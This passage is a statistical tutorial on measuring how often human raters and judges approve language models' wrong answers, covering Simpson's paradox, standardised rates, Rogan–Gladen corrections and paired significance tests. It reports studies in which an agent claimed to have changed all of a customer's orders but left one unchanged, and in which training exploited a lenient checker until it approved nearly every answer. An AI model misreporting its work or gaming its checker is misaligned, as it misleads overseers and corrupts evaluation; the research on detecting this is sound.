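| Questions | Errors before training | Approved | Errors after training | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (600) | 300 | 60 (20%) | 60 | 9 (15%) |
| Hard (400) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 240 | 132 (55%) |
| All (1,000) | 600 | 240 (40%) | 300 | 141 (47%) |

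The false-positive rate falls by 5 points on easy questions and by 5 points on hard ones, but the pooled rate rises by 7. The pooled rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the errors. Hard questions accounted for half of the errors before training and 80% afterwards, so the average moved towards the higher rate:

before: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%

after: 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 55% = 47%

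With rates of 15% on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, the reversal occurs only if hard questions make up more than 62.5% of the errors, which puts the pooled rate above 40%. If training had left 144 errors on easy questions instead of 60, at the same 15% rate, the pooled rate would have stayed at 40%.

Accuracy can't reverse like this. Both models answered the same questions, so pooled accuracy is 0.6 times the accuracy on easy questions plus 0.4 times the accuracy on hard ones, before and after training. Here it rises from 50% to 90% on easy questions and from 25% to 40% on hard ones, and the total rises from 40% to 70%. With fixed weights, a rise in both groups always produces a rise overall. The same goes for any other measure that divides by all the questions:

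| Measure | Divided by | Can it reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, approval rate, undetected-error share, rater error rate | All questions | No |
| True-positive rate | Correct answers | Yes |
| False-positive rate | Wrong answers | Yes |
| Error share among approved answers | Approved answers | Yes |

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, made the same distinction in a different setting. They asked when a model trained for a high average score on single examples will also do well on a score for the whole data set. The two scores are identical for accuracy, because every example adds 1 to the denominator, but they can differ for precision and recall, because some examples add nothing to it. If we treat the rater as the classifier, recall is the true-positive rate and precision is 1 minus the error share among approved answers.

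Even with fixed weights, a pooled gain can hide a loss in one group. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used direct preference optimisation to reduce gender bias in three open models, then tested them for nine kinds of bias. Half of the test questions gave enough information for a definite answer. The other half were ambiguous, so the right answer was something like "unknown". Pooled accuracy improved for most kinds of bias, but on the ambiguous half, accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. This is another reason to look at the groups separately, though it isn't Simpson's paradox, since the two halves moved in different directions.

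### Standardising the false-positive rate

Demographers who compare death rates in an old and a young population apply both sets of age-specific rates to one common age structure. We can do the same with errors:

1. Calculate each model's false-positive rate within each difficulty group.
2. Choose one mix of errors, such as the initial model's, which was half easy and half hard.
3. Average each model's rates using that mix as the weights.

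This gives the original 40% for the initial model and 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 55% = 35% for the trained model, so the standardised rate falls by 5 points. The pooled rate rose by 7 points, so the composition effect is 12 points. This equals the 30-point rise in hard questions' share of the errors multiplied by the 40-point gap between the groups' rates.

The initial model's mix is only one possible standard. The last column below shows what would happen if the rate on hard questions had risen from 60% to 65% instead of falling to 55%:

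| Mix of errors | Initial model | Trained model | Change | Change if the hard rate had risen to 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model's (50% hard) | 40% | 35% | −5 | 0 |
| Trained model's (80% hard) | 52% | 47% | −5 | +3 |
| Same as the questions (40% hard) | 36% | 31% | −5 | −1 |

The mix of easy and hard questions used for standardising does not affect the change in the standardised rate if the rate changes by the same amount in every group. If the rate falls in one group and rises in another, the mix can determine whether the standardised rate goes up or down. In that case no single figure is a fair summary, and a study should report the rates for each group first.

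### Measuring difficulty without circularity

If a question counts as hard whenever the initial model got it wrong, all of that model's errors are on hard questions, and the easy group has no false-positive rate before training. Using the initial model's success rate over several answers is better but still biased. Questions on which the model did badly by chance end up in the hard group, and they will look easier next time even if training changed nothing. Sorting by the trained model's results causes the same problem in reverse. Sorting by how often the study's raters approve wrong answers is worse still, because that is what the study is trying to measure.

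Question difficulty should therefore be measured without using the two models or their raters. One option is the human solve rate, the share of people in a separate sample who answer a question correctly. Measuring it takes a lot of work, and the sample has to suit the questions, because solve rates can't separate hard questions from harder ones if almost nobody can solve either. Expert ratings take less work, but a question can look harder than it is, so it helps to check the ratings against solve rates on a small sample of questions.

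Sometimes a feature of the question is enough to measure its difficulty. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) used the number of carries for additions and the number of letters for anagrams. They chose among such features by asking people how hard they expected various questions to be, then converted each feature to a scale from 0 to 100 representing the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, and finding the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scored about 92.

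This approach also has some theoretical support on simple, repetitive tasks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A model of errors in transformers* that small errors in a language model's attention mechanism accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong output. They derive from this a two-parameter curve relating accuracy to the complexity of tasks such as arithmetic. The parameters vary with the model and the prompt, so the same sum may be harder for one model than for another. This doesn't affect the grouping as long as each question stays in the same group for both models.

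For a large study, a third set of models is often the most practical way to measure difficulty. Several models from other developers answer every question, and each question's difficulty score is its share of wrong answers. These models should not share a base model or preference data with the models under study. Even then, language models may share blind spots that people don't have, so questions that are easy for models won't always be easy for raters.

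All of these measure how hard a question is to solve, whereas the false-positive rate depends on how hard an answer is to check. The two can differ greatly. A long anagram may take many minutes to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters. If the questions vary most in how hard their answers are to check, one could have a separate group of raters judge wrong answers from the third set of models, then sort the questions by how often those raters were fooled. This costs more, but it should remove more of the composition effect.

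Researchers should fix the measure of difficulty and the boundaries between groups before they see the verdicts. Otherwise, they can easily keep moving a boundary until a reversal appears or disappears.

### How many groups to use

Two groups are often too few, because the mix of errors can also change within a group. Suppose the hard group in the example contains both moderately hard and very hard questions:

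| Hard questions | Errors before training | Approved | Errors after training | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 150 | 75 (50%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Very hard | 150 | 105 (70%) | 180 | 108 (60%) |
| All hard | 300 | 180 (60%) | 240 | 132 (55%) |

The rate fell by 10 points in both halves of the group but by only 5 in the whole group. Standardising with two groups removed just part of the composition effect.

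The drawback of adding groups is that each contains fewer errors. With ten groups, the trained model would have an average of 30 errors in each, and the easiest group might have only 6, so a single verdict would move its rate by 17 points. Zhou and colleagues could use 30 groups because they had about 4.2 million answers. A study with 1,000 questions and human raters can probably use about three to five groups at most.

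A good model may make no errors in the easiest group, which leaves its false-positive rate there undefined, not zero. If the trained model had made no easy errors and someone entered 0%, its standardised rate would be 27.5%, but this would credit raters with catching errors the model never made. Letting the missing rate range from 0% to 100% would put the standardised rate anywhere from 27.5% to 77.5%, which is too wide a range to be useful. It is better to merge the group with its neighbour, or to compare the models only on the groups where both made errors. Here the second option would mean reporting the fall from 60% to 55% on hard questions and stating that the trained model made no easy errors.

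Another solution is to look for more errors on easy questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that several capable models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fail systematically on certain versions of simple mathematics problems. By sampling more heavily where failures were likely, they needed up to 156 times fewer answers than with uniform sampling. The extra errors can improve the estimate of how raters treat errors on easy questions, but they aren't a random sample of such errors, so the results need reweighting. The error labels also need checking, because when a strong model seems to get an easy question wrong, the fault is often in the benchmark, as Vendrow and colleagues found with simple word problems.

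### When the pooled rate is the right one

Users whose questions resemble the test questions, and who check answers as the raters do, will believe 47% of the trained model's wrong answers. The standardised figure of 35% describes a mix of errors that the trained model doesn't produce. It is useful for checking whether raters have become worse at catching errors of a given difficulty, but not for predicting what share of the model's errors users will miss.

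The pooled rate describes users only if the test questions match what they ask. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) borrows the operational profile from software engineering, which is the probability of each kind of task in actual use. People running the same program can meet failures at very different rates because they give it different tasks. Zhao illustrates this with a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

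With results for each difficulty group, we can recalculate the rates for any mix of questions. Consider one user whose questions are 90% easy and another whose questions are 90% hard:

| | 90% easy: before | 90% easy: after | 90% hard: before | 90% hard: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 52.5% | 15.0% | 72.5% | 55.0% |
| False-positive rate | 26% | 31% | 57% | 54% |
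| Undetected-error share | 13.5% | 4.7% | 41.5% | 29.9% |

The pooled false-positive rate rises for the first user and falls for the second, although the models and raters are the same. Both users receive fewer undetected errors. A benchmark of mostly hard questions would therefore have shown no reversal and would have greatly overstated how many undetected errors the first user receives.

### A large study of difficulty and human checking

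Zhou and colleagues' September 2024 paper in *Nature* is the best-known study of how these rates vary with difficulty. It covers 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open project. The researchers compared "raw" models with "shaped-up" ones, which had some further training to follow instructions or satisfy people. That category is broader than preference training, since it includes BLOOM models that had instruction tuning but no human feedback. The closest match to a before-and-after comparison is between three LLaMA 2 models and their chat versions, whose further training included RLHF.

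The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. Each model answered every question in 15 different phrasings, and simple programs sorted the replies into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Avoidant replies included refusals, hedges and text that didn't answer the question at all. The raw models often produced this last kind, so part of the fall in avoidance after further training came from a drop in such text rather than in admissions of ignorance.

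Shaped-up models gave more correct answers, but they also gave more incorrect ones, because avoidance fell so much, almost disappearing in GPT-4. Harder questions produced more errors in nearly every case, but even easy questions were never free of errors. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5-turbo came mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

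That last result is a problem for the assumption that training always fixes easy errors first. If training fixes hard errors instead, Simpson's paradox can make raters look better than they are. Suppose a model makes 60 easy errors and 240 hard ones, and raters approve 15% of the easy errors and 55% of the hard ones, for a pooled false-positive rate of 47%. Further training removes 180 hard errors and no easy ones, and the two rates rise to 20% and 60%. Raters now approve 12 of the 60 easy errors and 36 of the 60 hard ones, so the pooled rate falls to 40% even though the rate in each group rose by 5 percentage points.

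In a separate part of the study, people recruited online judged whether the models' outputs were correct, avoidant or incorrect, or answered "unsure". They typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for correct ones, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*. Zhou and colleagues plotted these mistakes against question difficulty and found very few ranges where they were rare enough to be safe. Those ranges were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. People could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong.

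The 10–40% range may not be a false-positive rate. Zhou and colleagues describe their measure as the frequency of non-avoidant cases in which people believed a wrong output. If the denominator is all non-avoidant answers, the measure is closer to the undetected-error share, and it would rise with difficulty simply because there are more errors to miss. An outside reviewer quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the participants were mostly non-experts, so specialists might do better on the science questions. The chart tracks difficulty, not training stage, so it doesn't show whether further training made wrong answers more convincing.

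The models tested in the paper are no longer current, and some were already out of date when it appeared. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and found the same pattern of success on hard questions and failure on easy ones. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The o1 models sometimes took over 100 seconds on a very hard question and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. These hand-picked examples show that such failures still happened, but not how often.

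More recent evidence is less direct. Kim and colleagues found systematic failures on simple mathematics problems, which suggests that models, at least smaller ones, still make errors on easy questions. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on open-ended tasks. Its definition of reliability includes whether an agent that can solve a task does so every time, which is different from whether its errors fall on hard questions. These later studies test the models, not the people checking them, so the 10–40% range shouldn't be applied to current models without a new human study.

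## Reading results in which accuracy and false positives both rise

The trained model in the running example makes fewer mistakes than the initial model, but raters catch a smaller share of the mistakes it does make. Three of the four usual summary figures for errors got worse after training, and one improved:

| Figure | Initial model | Trained model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (f) | 40.0% | 60.0% | How often do raters approve a wrong answer? |
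| Undetected-error share (u) | 20.0% | 21.0% | How many wrong answers get through per question asked? |
| Error share among approved answers (u / A) | 33.3% | 27.8% | How likely is an approved answer to be wrong? |
| Rater error rate (E) | 30.0% | 31.4% | How often is the rater's verdict wrong? |

### Who needs which figure

Someone auditing the raters needs both the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate, because raters who reject every answer have a false-positive rate of zero. The number of wrong answers approved rose only from 200 to 210, even though the false-positive rate rose from 40% to 60%, because there were fewer wrong answers to approve. The rise in the rate also overstates how much worse raters became on the same questions, because part of it comes from a change in which questions the model gets wrong.

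A user who acts on approved answers needs the error share among them. It fell, which could give the impression that raters had become more careful. Writing it as odds shows why that is wrong:

odds that an approved answer is wrong = (1 − c)/c × f/s

For the initial model this is 1 × 0.50 = 0.50, or one wrong answer for every two correct ones. For the trained model it is 0.54 × 0.71 = 0.38. The second factor, which describes the raters, got worse, but the first improved by slightly more. Each approved answer is now more likely to be correct, but there are more of them, so a user who acts on them all makes 210 mistakes instead of 200.

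The undetected-error share is useful to someone who has a fixed number of questions and wants to know how many wrong answers raters will approve. It rose by only 1 point, which looks like no change, although accuracy and the false-positive rate both rose a lot. It also doesn't measure what the user gains from approved answers. If raters rejected a random half of the trained model's approved answers, the share would fall to 10.5%, but they would also reject 273 correct answers.

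For a developer who trains on approval, the rater error rate E is the share of verdicts that reward a wrong answer or penalise a correct one. With the trained model, raters would reward 210 wrong answers and penalise 104 correct ones. But E also depends on the model's accuracy. If the raters had kept their original rates of s = 80% and f = 40%, higher accuracy alone would have lowered E to 27.0%. E instead rose modestly to 31.4%, because the gain in accuracy partly offset a large drop in the gap s − f, from 40 points to 24.

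That gap matters for further training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. If the checker's errors are random, the learning signal is proportional to the gap, so a fall from 40 points to 24 would remove 40% of the signal. The type of error can also matter, even when the gap is the same. In one set of programming experiments cited in the review, two checkers both had a gap of 30 points, but the model scored 16.0 when the checker mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly approved wrong ones, compared with 20.8 under a perfect checker. Human raters' errors are also unlikely to be random, so a developer should look at s and f separately.

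### When the figures move in opposite directions

Suppose the trained model keeps its accuracy of 65% and its true-positive rate of 84%, and only the false-positive rate varies:

| Trained model's f | u | u / A | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 24.4% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 24.3% | 27.9% |
| 60% | 21.0% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| 70% | 24.5% | 31.0% | 34.9% |
| 80% | 28.0% | 33.9% | 38.4% |
| Initial model, for comparison (f = 40%) | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |

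At 50%, the false-positive rate is 10 points higher than before training, yet the other three figures have all improved. Each of them has its own threshold:

- Undetected errors fall, despite a higher false-positive rate, if that rate grows by a smaller factor than the number of wrong answers shrinks. Wrong answers went from 500 to 350, a factor of 1.43, so the false-positive rate could rise to 57.1% before undetected errors increased.
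- The error share among approved answers falls if approved wrong answers grow by a smaller factor than approved correct ones. The latter went from 400 to 546, a factor of 1.365, which puts the threshold at a false-positive rate of 78%.
- The rater error rate falls if undetected errors drop by more than rejected correct answers rise. Raters rejected 4 more correct answers after training, so undetected errors would have to fall below 196, which means a false-positive rate under 56%.

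The running example, at 60%, is past two of the thresholds but well short of the third. The opposite conflict can occur when accuracy falls. If accuracy had fallen from 50% to 40% while the false-positive rate fell from 40% to 36%, undetected errors would have risen from 20.0% to 21.6% of all answers.

At a false-positive rate of 80%, an approved answer from the trained model is slightly more likely to be wrong than one from the initial model (33.9% against 33.3%), even though accuracy rose 15 points. Approval is also nearly useless as a filter now, because 35% of the trained model's answers are wrong and keeping only the approved ones lowers the risk of error by about 1 point. With the initial model, approval lowered that risk from 50% to 33.3%. If the false-positive rate reached 84%, the same as the true-positive rate, approval would not lower the risk at all.

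### A customer-service study with uninformative approval

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had AI customer-service agents handle requests from simulated retail and airline customers. They determined success mainly by automatic checks, such as whether the customer database ended up in the required state. Three people also rated 150 of the conversations from 1 to 7. The panel was satisfied (a rating of 5 or more) with 40 of them, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%).

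In one conversation, a customer asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders. The agent reported that it had made the changes, and the panel gave it 5.5 out of 7, but it had left one order unchanged.

The paper calls the 57.5% a "false-accept rate", which sounds like a false-positive rate. But the denominator is the 40 satisfactory conversations, so it is an error share among approved answers. The totals in the paper allow us to fill in all four cells:

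| | Panel satisfied | Panel not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 17 | 47 | 64 |
| Task failed | 23 | 63 | 86 |
| Total | 40 | 110 | 150 |

The false-positive rate is 23 of 86, or 26.7%, less than half the headline figure. The true-positive rate is 17 of 64, or 26.6%, so the panel was about as likely to be satisfied when the agent had failed as when it had succeeded.

The agent failed in 86 of the 150 conversations, a base failure rate of 57.3%. Picking 40 conversations at random would have given about the same failure rate as picking the 40 that satisfied the panel. Bodhwani and colleagues make this comparison and conclude that satisfaction is uninformative. They also test the 57.5% against 20%, the highest rate they would expect from a valid measure, and find it far higher. We learn little about the panel from that test, because even a moderately good rater would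 exceed 20% when most of the conversations are failures.

However, the panel was told to rate how it felt to be served by the agent, not whether the agent succeeded. The instructions warned that the service can feel great even when the agent hasn't solved the problem, and the raters couldn't see what the agent had done behind the scenes. The result is strong evidence against using satisfaction as a stand-in for success, but it doesn't show how well people would spot failures if asked to look for them.

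A language-model judge that could see the agent's actions and was told to check whether the agent had resolved the task did better than the panel. Of the conversations the judge accepted, 20.0% were failures, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations it scored. Comparing that 20.0% with the panel's 57.5% would exaggerate the difference, because the panel's sample contained more failures. Acceptance by the judge halved the risk of failure relative to its sample's base rate, whereas the panel's approval left the risk unchanged.

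The base rate can also change between two runs of the same evaluation. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the model that played the customer, the share of accepted conversations that were failures rose from 43.6% to 66.7%. But the new customer was harder to serve, and the failure rate over all conversations rose from 68% to 79%. By the odds formula, the share would have risen to about 58% even if the judge's ratio of f to s had stayed the same, so the change in the base rate accounts for roughly 14 of the 23 points.

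The same check applies to the shortcut rates from Ren and colleagues, which are also shares of approved answers, though here an answer is approved if it matches the answer key. GPT-5.5 took shortcuts in 21.0% of the solutions that matched the key and in 22.0% of all its solutions, so matching the key was hardly any evidence of sound reasoning.

### Correcting approval for rater errors

If every answer has a gold label, we can simply count the correct ones. Often, though, a team has gold labels for the initial model and only raters' verdicts for the trained one. It is then tempting to solve the approval formula for c, the calculation that earlier put the trained model's accuracy at 89% instead of 65%:

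c = (A − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both discuss for language-model judges. The numerator subtracts the approval that would occur if every answer were wrong, and the denominator rescales the rest. The correction needs s to be larger than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. When s and f are nearly equal, as in the customer-service panel, the formula divides by almost zero.

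The result depends on whose rates go into it:

| Rates used | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw approval) | | 75.6% |
| Initial model's s and f | (0.756 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) | 89.0% |
| Trained model's s and f | (0.756 − 0.60) / (0.84 − 0.60) | 65.0% |

With the initial model's rates, the correction increases the estimate's error from 10.6 points to 24. It attributes the whole 15.6-point rise in approval to better answers. At those rates, approval rises by only 0.4 points for each point of accuracy, so the correction gives an accuracy gain of 39 points, when the true gain is 15.

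Fiedler derives a formula for this error. In the notation used here, with Δs and Δf for the changes in the raters' two rates and c for the trained model's accuracy,

error = (c × Δs + (1 − c) × Δf) / (initial s − f)

which gives (0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.24. The higher false-positive rate contributes 17.5 of the 24 points, and the higher true-positive rate 6.5. A smaller initial gap would have amplified the same changes even more.

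The correction can also show an improvement where there was none. If training had left accuracy at 50% and changed only the raters' rates, approval would have been 72% and "corrected" accuracy 80%. In the variant with a false-positive rate of 80%, the estimate is 106.5%. That value is clearly wrong because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but an estimate of 89% looks plausible.

In the running example, raw approval rises by 15.6 points, which is close to the 15-point gain in accuracy only by luck. Approval overstates accuracy by 10 points before training and by 10.6 after, so the two errors nearly cancel. Fiedler found the same kind of cancellation in one comparison on engineering questions, where the uncorrected difference between two models was exactly right because a judge had underestimated both by about the same amount.

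### Why the raters' rates need measuring again

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the answers used to measure s and f differ in accuracy from the answers under test. In their simulation, accuracy on the first set ranged from 25% to 75% while accuracy on the tested answers stayed at 50%, and the estimates remained unbiased. The method assumes that the judge approves the same share of correct answers, and the same share of wrong ones, in both sets. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that evaluators normally use the same judge with the same instructions throughout. But s and f also depend on the answers being judged, which preference training changes.

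When Lee and colleagues tested the method on real comparisons between chatbots, they measured the judge's rates on a sample of each chatbot's own comparisons, so their good results don't support applying rates measured on one chatbot to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does apply rates across sources. It measures a judge's rates on pairs of scientific reviews that include AI-written ones and uses them for pairs written only by people, an assumption it calls "plausible but untested".

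Fiedler tested whether the judge's rates for one model can be reused for another. In the biology comparison mentioned earlier, the judge approved 98.8% of one model's correct answers but only 74.6% of the other's. Using the first model's rates for both put the second model's accuracy at 24.4% instead of 76.6%, and turned its lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 33. On mathematics questions, the judge's rates for the two models did not differ significantly, but sharing them still turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9. A non-significant difference in rates is therefore not enough to justify reusing them.

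False-positive rates also appear to change as models improve. In their review, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's, so its false-positive rate was 32% for the weaker model and 83% for the stronger. The study compares different models, however, and they note that nobody has directly measured how far fixed tests of a checker understate exploitable errors during training.

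In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums, using a checker that they had deliberately set to also accept wrong answers close to the right number. True accuracy rose at first, while the checker's false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. By then the checker was rewarding almost every answer, and learning stalled. If the researchers had used the false-positive rate from the first step to correct later approval, they would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy. Human raters are harder to exploit than a fixed rule, so their false-positive rate may not rise as quickly.

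Checking verdicts throughout training can catch such changes. *VeriCUA* (2026) logs every decision of a judge that rewards an agent for operating computer interfaces, and compares each with the actual outcome. For human raters, it would be enough to obtain gold labels for a random sample of answers drawn at each of several points in training.

With a labelled sample from the trained model, one can apply either the Rogan–Gladen correction with the new rates or prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference starts with accuracy in the labelled sample and adjusts it for any difference in approval between that sample and the full set. Suppose experts label 200 of the trained model's answers and find 64% correct, and raters approved 74% of those 200 but 75.6% of all 1,000. Multiplying the 1.6-point difference by a weight, about 0.3 for this model, adds about 0.5 points and gives an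 estimated accuracy of 64.5%.

The weight shrinks as the gap between s and f narrows, so uninformative verdicts have little effect on the result. On Fiedler's biology questions, this method gave the right direction but a lead of 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The Rogan–Gladen correction with each model's own rates gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The rates must also use the same unit as the figure they correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, measured how many kinds of error a judge detected. It warns that this measure can't properly correct the share of individual replies the judge flagged. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the correction had no flags to adjust, and only human labels could show how many errors there were.

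### What to report

The four counts for each model are the essential part of any report, because a reader can calculate every other figure from them. Printing each rate with its fraction prevents most confusion over denominators. The share of all answers that are wrong should appear next to the share of approved answers that are wrong, so readers can see how much approval reduces the risk of error. A note should give the source of the gold labels, the rule for refusals and partly correct answers, and the exact question put to raters. If only some answers have gold labels, the report should also give the size of each model's labelled sample and name the correction, as Fiedler recommends.

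For the running example, the minimum table is:

| | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, approved | 400 | 546 |
| Correct, rejected | 100 | 104 |
| Wrong, approved | 200 | 210 |
| Wrong, rejected | 300 | 140 |
| Approval rate | 600/1,000 = 60.0% | 756/1,000 = 75.6% |
| Share of all answers that are wrong | 500/1,000 = 50.0% | 350/1,000 = 35.0% |
| Error share among approved answers | 200/600 = 33.3% | 210/756 = 27.8% |
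| Undetected-error share | 200/1,000 = 20.0% | 210/1,000 = 21.0% |
| True-positive rate | 400/500 = 80.0% | 546/650 = 84.0% |
| False-positive rate | 200/500 = 40.0% | 210/350 = 60.0% |
| Rater error rate | 300/1,000 = 30.0% | 314/1,000 = 31.4% |
| Answers used to measure the raters' rates | All 1,000 of its own | All 1,000 of its own |

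## Estimating how certain the split is

The counts in the minimum table come from one set of questions and one group of raters, and a different set or group would have produced different counts. Of the three rates in the split, the false-positive rate is the least certain. It rests only on wrong answers, which grow scarce as accuracy rises. If a model answers 1,000 questions and raters approve 60% of its wrong answers, the 95% margin of error for that 60% is:

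| Accuracy | Wrong answers | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | ±4.3 |
| 65% | 350 | ±5.1 |
| 80% | 200 | ±6.8 |
| 90% | 100 | ±9.6 |
| 95% | 50 | ±13.6 |

The 95% margin of error for the false-positive rate f is 1.96 × √(f(1 − f) / number of wrong answers). The margin for the trained model's true-positive rate, which is estimated from 650 correct answers, is only 2.8 points.

### A paired test on the both-wrong questions

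Raters approved 145 of the initial model's answers to the 280 both-wrong questions and 168 of the trained model's. Pairing the verdicts shows how many changed:

| | Trained approved | Trained rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial approved | 108 | 37 | 145 |
| Initial rejected | 60 | 75 | 135 |
| Total | 168 | 112 | 280 |

McNemar's test uses only the 97 questions on which the verdict changed. If training had no effect on approval, about half of these would change in each direction. The test statistic is

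(60 − 37)² / (60 + 37) = 5.5

Chance alone gives a test statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the rise of 8.2 points is statistically significant (p = 0.02). The standard error of the rise is √((0.346 − 0.082²) / 280), or 3.5 points, where 0.346 is the share of verdicts that changed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 15.0 points.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the traditional "exact" version of the test and prefer either the version above or a variant called mid-p. The exact test is meant to raise false alarms at most 5% of the time, but it averaged 2% in their scenarios, so it misses real changes. With 97 changed verdicts, the mid-p and exact tests give similar results (p = 0.020 and 0.025), but in one of their medical examples, with 22 changes, they gave 0.035 and 0.053 respectively.

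Pairing narrows the interval because two models tend to get the same questions wrong (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Treating the two sets of 280 verdicts as unrelated would give a wider interval, from 0.0 to 16.4 points.

The rise in the pooled false-positive rate, from 40% to 60%, is much more certain, with an interval of about 14 to 26 points. But more than half of that rise comes from the composition effect, so it is a poorer measure of how raters treat errors.

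### Allowing for differences between raters

McNemar's test assumes that the 280 pairs are independent. Suppose that 10 raters judged 28 pairs each. Some raters may find the trained model's style more convincing than others do, and then the changes within one rater's batch will resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures this resemblance. With m pairs per rater, it multiplies the variance by the design effect:

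1 + (m − 1) × ICC = 1 + 27 × 0.05 = 2.35

The interval widens by a factor of √2.35, or about 1.5, to between −2.3 and 18.7 points, which includes zero. An ICC of 0.017 would have been enough to make it include zero. With only ten raters, the multiplier should also be 2.26 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval further, to between −3.9 and 20.3 points.

The 0.05 is an assumption. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical when whole clinics or teaching programmes receive an intervention, but raters may differ from clinics. The relevant correlation is that of the changes, which Kotawala (2026) also uses in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. If a rater is equally lenient with both models, much of that leniency cancels out. Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. In one of Kotawala's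 comparisons, the questions were grouped into 14 subjects of about 859 each, and an ICC of 0.036 raised the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models from 432 to 13,621.

A study can avoid assuming an ICC by using each rater's result. Suppose the ten raters' net changes (newly approved minus newly rejected) were 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −4, which add up to 23. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes an adjusted McNemar test by Durkalski and colleagues. When all batches are the same size, the test divides the square of the total by the sum of the squared net changes. That gives 529 / 213 = 2.5, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

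Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring raters in real data. They resampled human ratings of safety and offensiveness, randomly altered 30% of the responses in one copy, and counted how many ratings it took to detect that the altered copy was worse. For social media comments rated in batches, with accuracy as the metric, it took 500 ratings if they ignored the batches and 2,500 if they kept each batch's raters together. People disagree more about offensiveness than about arithmetic, so the gap between the two counts may be smaller for correctness.

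In the running example, ignoring raters makes the standard error 35% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small.

Questions can also be clustered, for example when several are about the same passage. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

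### Who judges the two answers

The riskiest design has one group of raters judge the initial model's answers and another group judge the trained model's. If individual raters' false-positive rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average rates of two groups of five will differ by about 6 points by chance, which is nearly as much as the 8.2-point rise, and adding more questions won't reduce that difference.

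Having the same rater judge both answers removes most of the variation caused by differences between raters, but the second verdict may depend on the first. If the answers conflict, the rater can tell that at least one is wrong, a clue that ordinary users don't get. Leaving a long gap between the two judgments and randomizing their order helps, though the rater may still remember the question.

A good compromise is for every rater to judge equal numbers of answers from each model, but never both answers to the same question. Each rater's leniency then largely cancels out when the models are compared. Because different raters judge the two answers in each pair, the simple design effect doesn't apply, and the study needs one of the methods below that account for questions and raters together.

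Using several raters per answer reduces the noise from individual verdicts but not the variation between questions. Suppose two thirds of the variance in the paired changes comes from individual verdicts. Averaging three raters' verdicts would then cut the number of both-wrong questions needed by 44%, but the study would pay for 67% more verdicts. One rater per answer is therefore the better use of money unless both-wrong questions are scarce, in which case several raters are better. Pandita and colleagues also found that the best number for accuracy varied by dataset, from one rating per item on the social media comments to 40 on a set of conversations.

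### Sample size for a 10-point rise

Let d be the share of verdicts expected to change and δ the rise to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of both-wrong questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

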